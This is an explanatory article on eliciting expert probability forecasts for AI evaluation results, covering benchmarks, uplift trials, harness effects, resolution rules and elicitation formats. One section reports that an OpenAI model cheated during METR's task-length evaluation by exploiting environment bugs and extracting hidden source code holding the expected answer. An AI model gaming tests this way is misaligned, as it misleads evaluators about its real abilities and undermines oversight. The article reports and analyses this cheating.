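# Eliciting probability distributions from experts about AI evaluation outcomes

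## What does an expert forecast when asked about an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system, or of people using one, that yields a measurable result. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run evaluations to find out what a system can do, and some test for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a virus. Before a test, its planners can ask experts what result they expect and how unsure they are. Elicitation means asking in a structured way, so that experts express their beliefs as probabilities. O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), dates the serious use of such judgments in decision-making to the 1960s and 1970s, and his own case study is about long-term illness among elderly people in the UK. People who forecast AI evaluations have borrowed these methods, most of which come from fields like statistics and psychology.

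### The kinds of result

The expert forecasts the number that the test will produce. This is a narrower question than how capable or dangerous the system is, and everyone can later check the answer. The number can be one of several kinds, and assigning probabilities works differently for each.

Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a system scores between 0% and 100%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), for example, reports a run in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. If an expert expects a score near either end of the scale, such as 95%, an honest statement of their uncertainty will probably be lopsided, because the actual score can be at most five points higher but up to 95 points lower.

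An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that compares how people do on a task with and without AI help, and its result is a pair of success rates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to large language models and 76 others the internet alone, and 5.2% of the first group and 6.6% of the second completed three core laboratory tasks. People usually care about the difference between the groups, but separate forecasts for the two rates do not determine a forecast for the difference, because an expert who overrates novices in general will be too high on both. O'Hagan considers getting a joint forecast for several linked quantities a challenge for all the leading methods.

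Task length is the longest task a system can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An expert might expect four hours for an upcoming model, and may well find two hours and eight hours about equally likely. Since task length also has no upper limit, it is natural to think in multiples (half as long, twice as long) rather than in hours added or subtracted.

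Experts also forecast when results will cross a threshold, such as AI systems outperforming human specialists on a test. According to a post for METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, this happened in biology in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters can't be sure in advance that a threshold will ever be crossed, so their probabilities for dates within the forecast period must add up to less than 100%, with the remainder assigned to "not within this period".

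### Probability distributions, with a success rate as the example

Suppose an expert forecasts what share of the AI-assisted group in an uplift trial will succeed. She gives five values: 4%, 9%, 16%, 26% and 45%. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the result will fall below the first value, a 25% chance that it will fall below the second, and 50%, 75% and 95% chances that it will fall below the third, fourth and fifth.

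Each of her values is a quantile, meaning that the outcome falls below it with a stated probability. Her 50% quantile, or median, is 16%, so she thinks the result is as likely to be above 16% as below it. She gives a 90% probability that the result will fall between her 5% and 95% quantiles, which are 4% and 45%. The percentages are easy to confuse because she is forecasting a percentage of people and also states her probabilities in percent.

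A probability distribution is the complete version of such a statement. It assigns a probability to every range of results, and one can draw it in two ways that contain the same information. The cumulative distribution is a curve that gives the chance that the result will be at or below each value. Hers passes through 25% at a success rate of 9%, through 50% at 16%, and reaches 100% at the right-hand edge. The density is a curve that shows where the probability is concentrated, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the result falls between them. She puts a quarter of the probability between 9% and 16%, roughly 3.6% per point, and a fifth between 26% and 45%, about 1% per point. The density is therefore tall on the left with a long tail to the right.

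Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the outcome nine times out of ten, so a single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated. O'Hagan reports that in experiments where people gave 95% ranges, perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. He notes that researchers may unconsciously choose quiz questions with surprising answers, which would explain some of the misses. He also suspects that people don't really distinguish between one high probability and another. In a small exercise on his training courses, participants had to name a journey time that a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport would stay under. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% confident about, and others for one they were "almost sure" about. Both groups' answers averaged around 90 minutes.

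### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a second expert also has a median of 16%, but a 90% range of only 14% to 18%. If the planners had asked each expert for a single best estimate, they would have received the same answer from both. Suppose also that the developer has set an alarm level at a success rate of 30%, above which it will add safeguards.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
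| 5% quantile | 4% | 14% |
| Median | 16% | 16% |
| 95% quantile | 45% | 18% |
| Chance that the result exceeds 30% | about 18% | practically zero |

The last row, the chance of a result above 30%, has to be worked out from the experts' answers. The first expert's 75% quantile is 26% and her 95% quantile is 45%, so her chance is between 5% and 25%. Drawing a smooth curve through all five of her values narrows this to about 18%. The second expert's stated range limits the chance to at most 5%, and any ordinary smooth curve makes it negligible. The first expert thinks the developer should have the safeguards ready, because there is nearly a one-in-five chance of needing them, while the second sees no point in preparing.

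A single number is also ambiguous, because an expert asked for a "best guess" could reasonably give the most likely result, the median or the average. On the first expert's curve, the most likely result is around 9%, the median is 16%, and the average is about 19%, because the long right-hand tail pulls the average up.

The second expert's narrow range may not mean that he knows more. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects and found that forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate. The study was not about AI evaluations specifically, but it is a reason to record the width of each expert's range and then check it against the results.

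### Where the uncertainty comes from

An expert can be unsure about the result because she does not know how capable the system is. This is the kind of uncertainty most people have in mind, and it is largest for systems that don't exist yet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed domain experts and superforecasters (generalists who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) about the trial by Hong and colleagues and about repeats of it with newer models. Even after learning how badly the novices had done in 2025, the median respondent expected the AI-assisted success rate to rise to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

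An expert can also be unsure how the evaluators will run the test. A language model works on software tasks inside a harness, the surrounding program that supplies its tools, retries failed steps and decides when to stop. The 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 came from a standardised harness, while the same model reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites variation from the harness alone of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on a related benchmark. Papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as an advance. An expert who knew the model perfectly could therefore still be wrong by ten points if she didn't know the harness. Longer tests do not remove this kind of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation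 from the prompt's wording, or from the choice of model that grades the answers, does not shrink as evaluators add test items.

The conditions of an uplift trial also include its participants. According to the METR post, written by someone who helped run the wet-lab trial, the trial measured the models' best performance together with people's ability to use them. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, though pictures of an experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. Anyone forecasting that trial had to predict how participants would use the models as well as what the models could do.

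The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in sampling. A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and the benchmark's questions are only some of those its makers could have written. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats these as separate kinds of noise. The second kind matters only if the forecast is about similar questions in general. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all similar questions in its *New Report* on statistical models for evaluations.

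Chance strongly affects the result of a trial with few participants, so the second expert's range of 14% to 18% is too narrow as a forecast of that result. Even if he knew for certain that 16% of all such novices would succeed with AI help, the success rate in a group of 77 would depend on who signed up, and would fall between roughly 9% and 23% nine times out of ten. His range covers only three possible results (11, 12 or 13 successes) and would contain the outcome little more than a third of the time. He may have given a good answer to a different question, about the underlying rate, but planners would have to ask him which question he was answering.

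Knowing why an expert's range is wide helps planners choose a remedy. They can remove much of the doubt about test conditions by describing them to the expert, and a larger sample reduces the effect of chance. The evaluation itself is usually meant to reduce doubt about capability.

### Why ask before the result is known

Once people know a result, they tend to feel that they expected it. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a 1949 demonstration of this by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. He listed findings from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, each with a ready explanation. One was that men from the countryside were in better spirits than city men because they were used to hardship. He then revealed that the real findings contradicted every item on his list.

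Experiments on this hindsight bias have had more mixed results than its fame suggests. Slovic and Fischhoff studied in 1977 how people judge experiments whose outcome they already know. A repeat with 608 participants found the bias again, at 0.40 standard deviations, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's founding 1975 experiment. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 presenters of conference posters how expected their results seemed in retrospect. The answers had no relation to whether the presenters had registered their study plans in advance (a correlation of −.01), according to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*.

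This weakens the claim that writing forecasts down changes how researchers feel afterwards. There is still a case for recording them, because with dated distributions on file, it matters little what anyone remembers expecting.

Readers can also use the forecasts on file to measure how surprising a result is, which is most useful when a study finds no effect. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, propose comparing a result with the average expert prediction instead of with zero. In the wet-lab trial, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI-assisted group, about 21 people, would succeed, but only four did. Without the forecasts, readers could have thought that everyone had expected "no significant difference".

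How surprising a result is depends on the width of the forecast as well as its centre. Both imaginary experts centred their forecasts on 16%, and the actual result was 5.2%. That is a mild surprise to the first, who had given a result that low or lower a chance of around 8%, and a much bigger one to the second, who had almost ruled it out. Vivalt writes in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* that when a result is surprising, there may be a fault in the study's design or, if the study is sound and the finding holds up, the experts have to change their view of the world.

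Asking early also reveals disagreements while a test can still address them. Before the wet-lab trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would manage the tasks without AI. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median virologist said 30% and the median superforecaster said 8%. The trial could settle this because it included an internet-only group, in which 6.6% succeeded. Such evaluations are expensive (the METR post says this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year), and a survey beforehand can show where the money would be most useful. If two experts disagree about the AI-assisted group but agree about the internet-only group, they disagree about the models. If they differ by as much on both groups, the disagreement is probably about novices, and a trial without a control group would not resolve it.

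## What must be settled about an evaluation before it can be forecast?

Planners can compare experts' forecasts with each other, or with the result, only if every expert is forecasting the same number. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, treat this clarity as a condition for measuring accuracy, because someone has to be able to tell afterwards whether the forecast event happened. Planners achieve it by writing a resolution rule, which fixes in advance which measurement will count as the outcome.

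A question can sound precise and still lack such a rule. For example, experts might have been asked in August 2026 to forecast the score of OpenAI's next model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published its results for that model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve scores, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%.

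### Which system, and by when

Part of that spread comes from reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. With the same harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. Astra scored 35.2% with the setting at "none", twice its score at low effort. A model's name therefore doesn't fully describe the system under test.

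Safeguards cause a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 diverts requests to an older model when its safeguards flag them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is either 93.18% or 55.56%, depending on how testers treat the diverted questions. Planners should ask about the version with safeguards if they care about what ordinary users can do with a model, and about the version without them if they worry about stolen or jailbroken models.

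Often the planners can't name the model because it doesn't exist yet, so they ask for the best score by some date. The outcome is then the highest of many scores, and each additional model, setting or run can raise it. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so a lucky high score is not averaged with others. The date also needs care, because ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days after a model's public release to publish a score, and a model released just before the deadline may not have a score until after it.

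### The harness, and how much effort goes into the test

Most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With these features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with its developer's own tools.

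OpenAI had argued for the change in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the history grew. With both settings changed, it scored 38.3%. A developer has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect too. An expert forecasting in August would have had only one official harness to consider, but by September there were two. The rule should name the harness and cover the case where the evaluators add another.

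Without such a rule, people compare scores obtained under different conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes the improvement look like 92 points, when it was 55 on the Standard harness alone.

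Getting the best performance out of a model also takes money, computing time and repeated attempts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), because a growing number of models were running out. It then repeated the test for only a selection of recent strong models. Epoch also lists possible reasons why OpenAI's FrontierMath scores differ from Epoch's: a more powerful harness, more computing, or a different subset of problems. The rule therefore has to specify who runs the test.

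The number of attempts matters too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. The two sets of six overlapped only partly, so counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives eight (17%).

Planners can find most of these details in an evaluator's published methods, but should check that the evaluator still follows them. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the cheapest of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

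### What counts as a success

A model can also reach the right answer in a way the evaluators never intended. METR (2026) found this when estimating the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes with a 50% success rate. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The task-length estimate depends almost entirely on how evaluators treat such attempts.

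| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval in the middle row is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

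Suppose an expert had forecast a median of 16 hours, with a 90% range from 6.4 to 40 hours. Under METR's standard method, the outcome is 11.3 hours, which is close to her 27% quantile, so she did well. With the same knowledge of the model, she would have done badly if cheating attempts were excluded, because the outcome would be 71 hours and a smooth curve through her values puts less than a 0.5% probability on a result that high.

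METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Planners who had asked experts to forecast "METR's estimate" would have needed to decide beforehand whether a figure that METR does not consider robust still counts. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an expert would want to see those before answering.

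More ordinary scoring choices can also change results. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 FrontierMath problems, eight had network errors or timeouts. Epoch sent those straight to scoring, where they mostly counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Experts also need to know what the scale means. The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, though an expert might expect 100% because humans can solve every game.

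### When the test changes or never takes place

Evaluators correct their tests, sometimes heavily. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, which left 338 of the original 350. An expert who rightly believed that a model could solve nearly all the problems could still have been wrong to forecast a near-perfect score on the first version, because a correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account on an agency's blog, reports that all scores rose and rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, a forecast of which of two models would do better was more likely to hold after the correction than a forecast of either score.

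Even a single version contains several possible task sets. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath's first version, has 48 non-public problems. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of them, and only Epoch AI has access to the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI can see, 55% on the rest and 38% overall. This gap is the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped.

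Planners can handle corrections by tying the question to a numbered version of the benchmark, or by accepting whatever the evaluator's page shows on a stated day. A numbered version keeps the question stable, but the evaluator may stop running new models on it. The stated day matters because even small repairs can change old scores. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted scores it had already published for several models.

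If the evaluators cancel the test, planners can declare the question void, name a substitute test, or treat "no result" as an outcome with its own probability. Voiding is the simplest, but it changes what the expert should forecast, which is now the result on the assumption that there will be one. This matters if developers are more likely to abandon tests that are going badly. A completed test may also stay unpublished. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it. (METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

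A rule for the August question about ARC-AGI-3 might have looked like this:

> The outcome is the score of the first new OpenAI model for which ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI-3 results after 1 September 2026. We use the score that ARC Prize's website shows 30 days after first publication for the semi-private tasks, with the Standard harness and the highest reasoning effort reported. If ARC Prize invalidates the result for cheating, the outcome is zero. If ARC Prize changes the tasks, the harness or the scoring method before testing the model, or publishes no such result by 31 December 2026, the question is void.

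Under this rule, the score to compare with the forecasts is 62.7%. Someone could reasonably object to several of the rule's choices. Scoring cheating as zero, for instance, mixes a forecast of ability with a forecast of conduct. But the experts would have known about that choice and could have put some probability on a score of zero.

### The true rate and the observed rate

A rule for an uplift trial has to say whether experts should forecast the true rate, among all such novices, or the observed rate in the group that takes part. If the true rate is *p* and the group has *n* members who succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the observed rate, a measure of how far it typically strays from the true one, is

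√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the true success rate is 10% in a group of 77 people, the size of the AI-assisted group in the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/77) = 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points. The expected number of successes is 7.7, and roughly nine out of ten such trials would have between 4 and 12, for observed rates from 5% to 16%. The AI-assisted group in the real trial had four successes. A true rate of 10% would produce four or fewer about one time in ten, so the result doesn't rule out that rate.

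All of this assumes that the expert knows the true rate, which she doesn't. Her uncertainty about it adds to the sampling error, and the two combine as variances (squared standard deviations). If she expects a true rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, her forecast of the observed rate should have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, nearly a third wider. With 770 people in the group it would be 4.1 points, and the distinction between the true and observed rates would hardly matter.

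Differences between groups are even noisier. If novices succeed 10% of the time with or without AI help, and the two groups have 77 and 76 people, the difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. An expert who is certain that AI has no effect should therefore give a 90% range of about −8 to +8 points for the observed difference.

The same formula roughly reproduces the margins Epoch reported for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of FrontierMath: 3 points for a score of 38% on 290 problems, and 6 points for 19% on 48 problems. But these margins are too wide if the rule specifies those exact 48 problems, because only the variation between runs remains. GPT-5 Pro's two runs had different results on four problems, which suggests a standard deviation of around 1.4 problems, or 3 points, for a single run, compared with 5 points from the formula. That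 estimate is rough, since it comes from two runs on different harnesses, but it gives an idea of how much the wording of the rule can change how wide a forecast should be.

### Questions that only a later opinion can settle

For some questions, no test exists. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Since no measurement can establish which scenario fits best, the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of that scenario in the experts' view.

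*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) disputed this reading. It first objected that the report had dropped the words "best matching", which mattered because someone who expected AI progress to stall completely would still have to favour the slow scenario, though it describes considerable progress. Its more serious objection was that panelists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

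A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Let *p* be an expert's probability that progress really is rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would then choose "rapid", and *b* the share who would choose it anyway. The vote share she should expect on average is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If the panel always agrees on the truth, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so the expected share equals her probability. But if she thinks 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% would if it isn't, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of only 7.5%. If she thinks those figures are 80% and 0%, the same expected share implies 29%. It was also unclear from the question's wording whether she should give the average or another summary, such as the median. If an expert sees a 51% chance that progress will be so clearly rapid that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance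 that nobody does, her average is 51% but her median is 100%.

One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, accepted the point about "best matching" but defended most of the rest. The instructions had told panelists that reasonable people might disagree about the scenarios and that they should pick the best overall match. The author argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that predicting the panel's verdict let the institute reward accuracy on a question that otherwise has no checkable answer. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments. The author added that most LEAP questions have easily checked outcomes.

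This is a good defence of asking about the panel's verdict, but the answers are still not probabilities. The institute eventually changed its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. It could have obtained a probability by asking experts how likely "rapid" was to receive more of the panel's votes than either of the other scenarios.

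## How do the question formats turn a belief into a distribution?

An expert can't write down a probability for every possible score, so planners ask for a handful of numbers and fill in the rest. In a fixed-probability format, the planners choose the probabilities and the expert supplies the values ("What success rate does the result have a 25% chance of falling below?"). In a fixed-value format, the planners choose the values and the expert supplies the probabilities ("How likely is a success rate below 10%?"). In the density format, a version of the fixed-value format, the expert divides 100% among ranges of the outcome or draws the curve. Some statisticians use other names for these formats. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) uses "variable interval" for fixed-probability methods and "fixed interval" for fixed-value methods.

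Oakley (2021) points out in *Getting Started with SHELF*, a guide to software for the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, that the expert supplies points on a cumulative distribution whichever format the question takes. In principle, all the formats therefore lead to the same curve. In practice, they tend to produce different mistakes and leave different parts of the curve to the analyst.

Suppose Forecaster A is predicting the success rate of the AI-assisted group in an uplift trial. Her 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are 4%, 10%, 16%, 26% and 45%. (These are the values of the first expert in the earlier example, except that the 25% quantile is 10% instead of 9%.)

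### Asking for values

The quickest method is to list the five probabilities and have Forecaster A type a value next to each. The values must rise with the probabilities, but people get them in the wrong order, for example by reading "25%" as the chance of a result *above* the value. Forecaster A would then enter 26% where 10% belongs, and vice versa. Software can easily catch this error.

Checking that an expert's values are in order won't catch every misunderstanding of the question. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how the drug company GSK first asked its experts for medians and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles). Some experts didn't really understand the terms, and their answers sometimes produced U-shaped distributions that looked nothing like their beliefs. This could happen if an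 expert took the quartiles to be the limits of what is plausible and answered 5%, 50% and 95%. Those answers give a one-in-four chance to a result below 5% and another one-in-four chance to a result above 95%.

Bisection avoids these terms by asking only for equal chances. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, sets out the steps. With Forecaster A, they would go like this:

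1. She names a range that she is sure will contain the result, say 0% to 80%.
2. She names the value that the result is as likely to exceed as to fall below: 16%.
3. She considers only results below 16% and splits them into two equally likely parts. The facilitator, who runs the interview, can ask where she would place the divider if she had £10 to bet and didn't mind which side she bet on. She says 10%.
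4. She splits the results above 16% in the same way, at 26%.
5. She checks that the four ranges (0–10%, 10–16%, 16–26% and 26–80%) seem equally likely. If she would rather bet on one than another, she moves the dividers.

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan supports asking for the range first because he thinks it makes experts consider extreme results before they settle on a central value. He also thinks that the two ends pull the median in opposite directions, so their effects should roughly cancel out. He has experts check the ends of their range by imagining a report that the true value lies just outside it. If an expert would believe the report, her range is too narrow.

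Dstl recommends obtaining the median by asking what the expert thinks is "most likely", which is questionable because that describes the mode. Forecaster A's mode is about 11%, and if she gave that answer in step 2, the later steps would divide two ranges that she doesn't consider equally likely.

In the tertile method, she divides the range into three equally likely parts instead of four. Her dividers would be at about 12% and 23%. She also gives a median as a check, since it should split the middle part into two equally likely halves.

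Fixed-probability questions don't work well when the outcome may never happen. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems won't cross some threshold within the forecast period can't give a 75% or 95% quantile for the crossing date. Planners should first ask how likely the crossing is at all, or ask for the probability that it will have happened by each of several dates.

### Asking for probabilities

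Planners using a fixed-value format might ask Forecaster A how likely the result is to be below 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Answers of 8%, 25%, 60% and 90% would be consistent with her cumulative distribution if straight lines join its points. The probabilities must also rise from one value to the next, since a result below 10% is also below 20%. Planners who care about one level, such as the developer's alarm level of 30% in the earlier example, can ask about it directly instead of reading the answer off a curve.

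The drawback is that the planners' values can influence the answers. O'Hagan showed this on his training courses with a question about the 2011 census of England and Wales. Participants judged how many of the 18.8 million people who gave an answer other than "Christian" were Muslim. About 90 of them gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. About 90 others answered in the opposite order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The participants were not a random sample, but the pattern appeared in nine of the ten courses. SHELF therefore doesn't use the method for individual judgments, but allows it for a group's final judgment, when the discussion has already brought up so many values that a few more should do little harm.

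A hybrid method takes the cut points from the expert's own answers. In Dstl's example, an expert gives a range of 100 to 300 units and a median of 160, and a formula uses these to set cut points at 140 and 210. The expert then gives a 20% chance of a result between 100 and 140 and a 10% chance of one between 210 and 300. Since half the probability lies on each side of the median, this leaves 30% for results between 140 and 160 and 40% for those between 160 and 210.

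### Bins, chips and drawn curves

In the most common density format, planners divide the scale into ranges, or bins, and the expert states a percentage for each. Forecaster A's five quantiles can be converted into bins. She puts 20% of her probability between 4% and 10%. If that is spread evenly over the six points, about 3% falls between 4% and 5%. Adding the 5% she puts below 4% gives 8% for the bin from 0% to 5%. The other bins work the same way.

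| Success rate | Probability | Width of bin | Density (probability per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 8% | 5 points | 1.7% |
| 5–10% | 17% | 5 points | 3.3% |
| 10–20% | 35% | 10 points | 3.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 20 points | 1.5% |
| 40–100% | 10% | 60 points | 0.2% |

A bin's density is its probability divided by its width. The bin from 20% to 40% holds nearly twice as much probability as the bin from 5% to 10%, but it is four times as wide, so its density is less than half as high. Any single result in it, such as 30%, is therefore less likely than a result of 7%. If software sets each bar's height to the bin's probability and ignores its width, the chart will exaggerate the wide bins, and an expert who checks her answers by eye may change answers that were right.

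Translating the bins back into quantiles changes her answers. Interpolating with straight lines again gives quantiles of about 3%, 10%, 17%, 30% and 70%. Most are close to the originals, but her 95% quantile has moved from 45% to 70%, because the bins record only that a tenth of her probability lies between 40% and 100%. Her chance of a result above the alarm level also rises, from 21% to 25%. The planners could have avoided most of these changes by placing bin edges at 30% and 60%.

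The expert can also assign probabilities to the bins by distributing a fixed number of chips among them. The share of chips in a bin is her probability for it. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) traces this "roulette" method to a 1987 paper by Gore. Dstl suggests ten bins and between ten and twenty chips. The worked example in *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) uses twenty chips, so each is worth 5%.

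Twenty chips can represent a belief only coarsely. On ten equal bins from 0% to 100%, Forecaster A would put five chips on 0–10%, seven on 10–20%, four on 20–30%, two on 30–40% and one on 40–50%. That leaves one chip for the five bins above 50%, each of which should get about a fifth of a chip. Wherever she puts it, one of these bins gets too much and four get nothing. Her five chips on 0–10% also can't show that she considers 8% much more likely than 2%. More chips would help her spread probability across the upper bins, and narrower bins at the low end would help her distinguish 2% from 8%.

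On a screen, the expert may set a slider for each bin, or place a few points that the software joins into a line, which she then drags into shape. Drawing a line takes no more work for fifty bins than for five. Other tools start with a ready-made curve. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, participants in a survey about inflation gave a minimum and a maximum, then used two sliders to adjust the curve's average and spread. This method is fast and guarantees a smooth distribution, but participants could express only beliefs that fit the chosen family of curves.

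When experts type percentages, the bins often don't add up to 100%. Software can rescale them, but this assumes that every entry is too high or too low by the same proportion. If Forecaster A enters 8%, 17%, 35%, 30% and 30%, the total is 120%, and rescaling cuts every entry by a sixth, which leaves 25% in the top bin. A slip in the last entry is the likelier explanation, so it is better to show her the total and let her fix it.

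The planners' choice of bins also affects the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single bottom category, "less than 60", gave it 7.7% on average. Those who saw it split into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50" gave the two a combined 10.4%. O'Hagan notes that the sample was small, but a classic 1978 experiment on why a car might fail to start found the same tendency. If Forecaster A moved a quarter of the way from her real beliefs towards an even spread of 20% in each of five bins, her top bin would rise from 10% to 12.5%. Quantile questions avoid this problem, and *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, lists this as an advantage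 over roulette.

O'Hagan also worries that experts arrange their chips into a pleasing shape instead of thinking about probabilities. Dallow and colleagues noticed that experts often felt they had to produce a symmetrical bell curve because they had seen so many in their statistical training. GSK still came to prefer chips to quartiles because its experts found chips more intuitive, but SHELF's own guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles. A later section covers experiments that compared the accuracy of the formats.

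### Fitting a curve

In every format, the analyst has to decide how to spread probability between and beyond the expert's answers. The simplest choice is to join the points on the cumulative distribution with straight lines, as in the calculations above. TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions* gives the example of an expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 10, 40 and 65. She has put 45% of her probability between 10 and 40 but hasn't said which of those values are likelier, so the analyst treats them all as equally likely. The density is then flat within each interval, at 1.5% per point between 10 and 40 and 1.8% per point between 40 and 65. Few people believe that their probability density jumps at exactly 40, but this method adds as little as possible to what the expert said.

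Alternatively, the analyst can choose a smooth curve from a standard family. For scores between 0% and 100%, the usual choice is the beta family. If *x* is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, the density is proportional to

*x*^(*a* − 1) · (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1),

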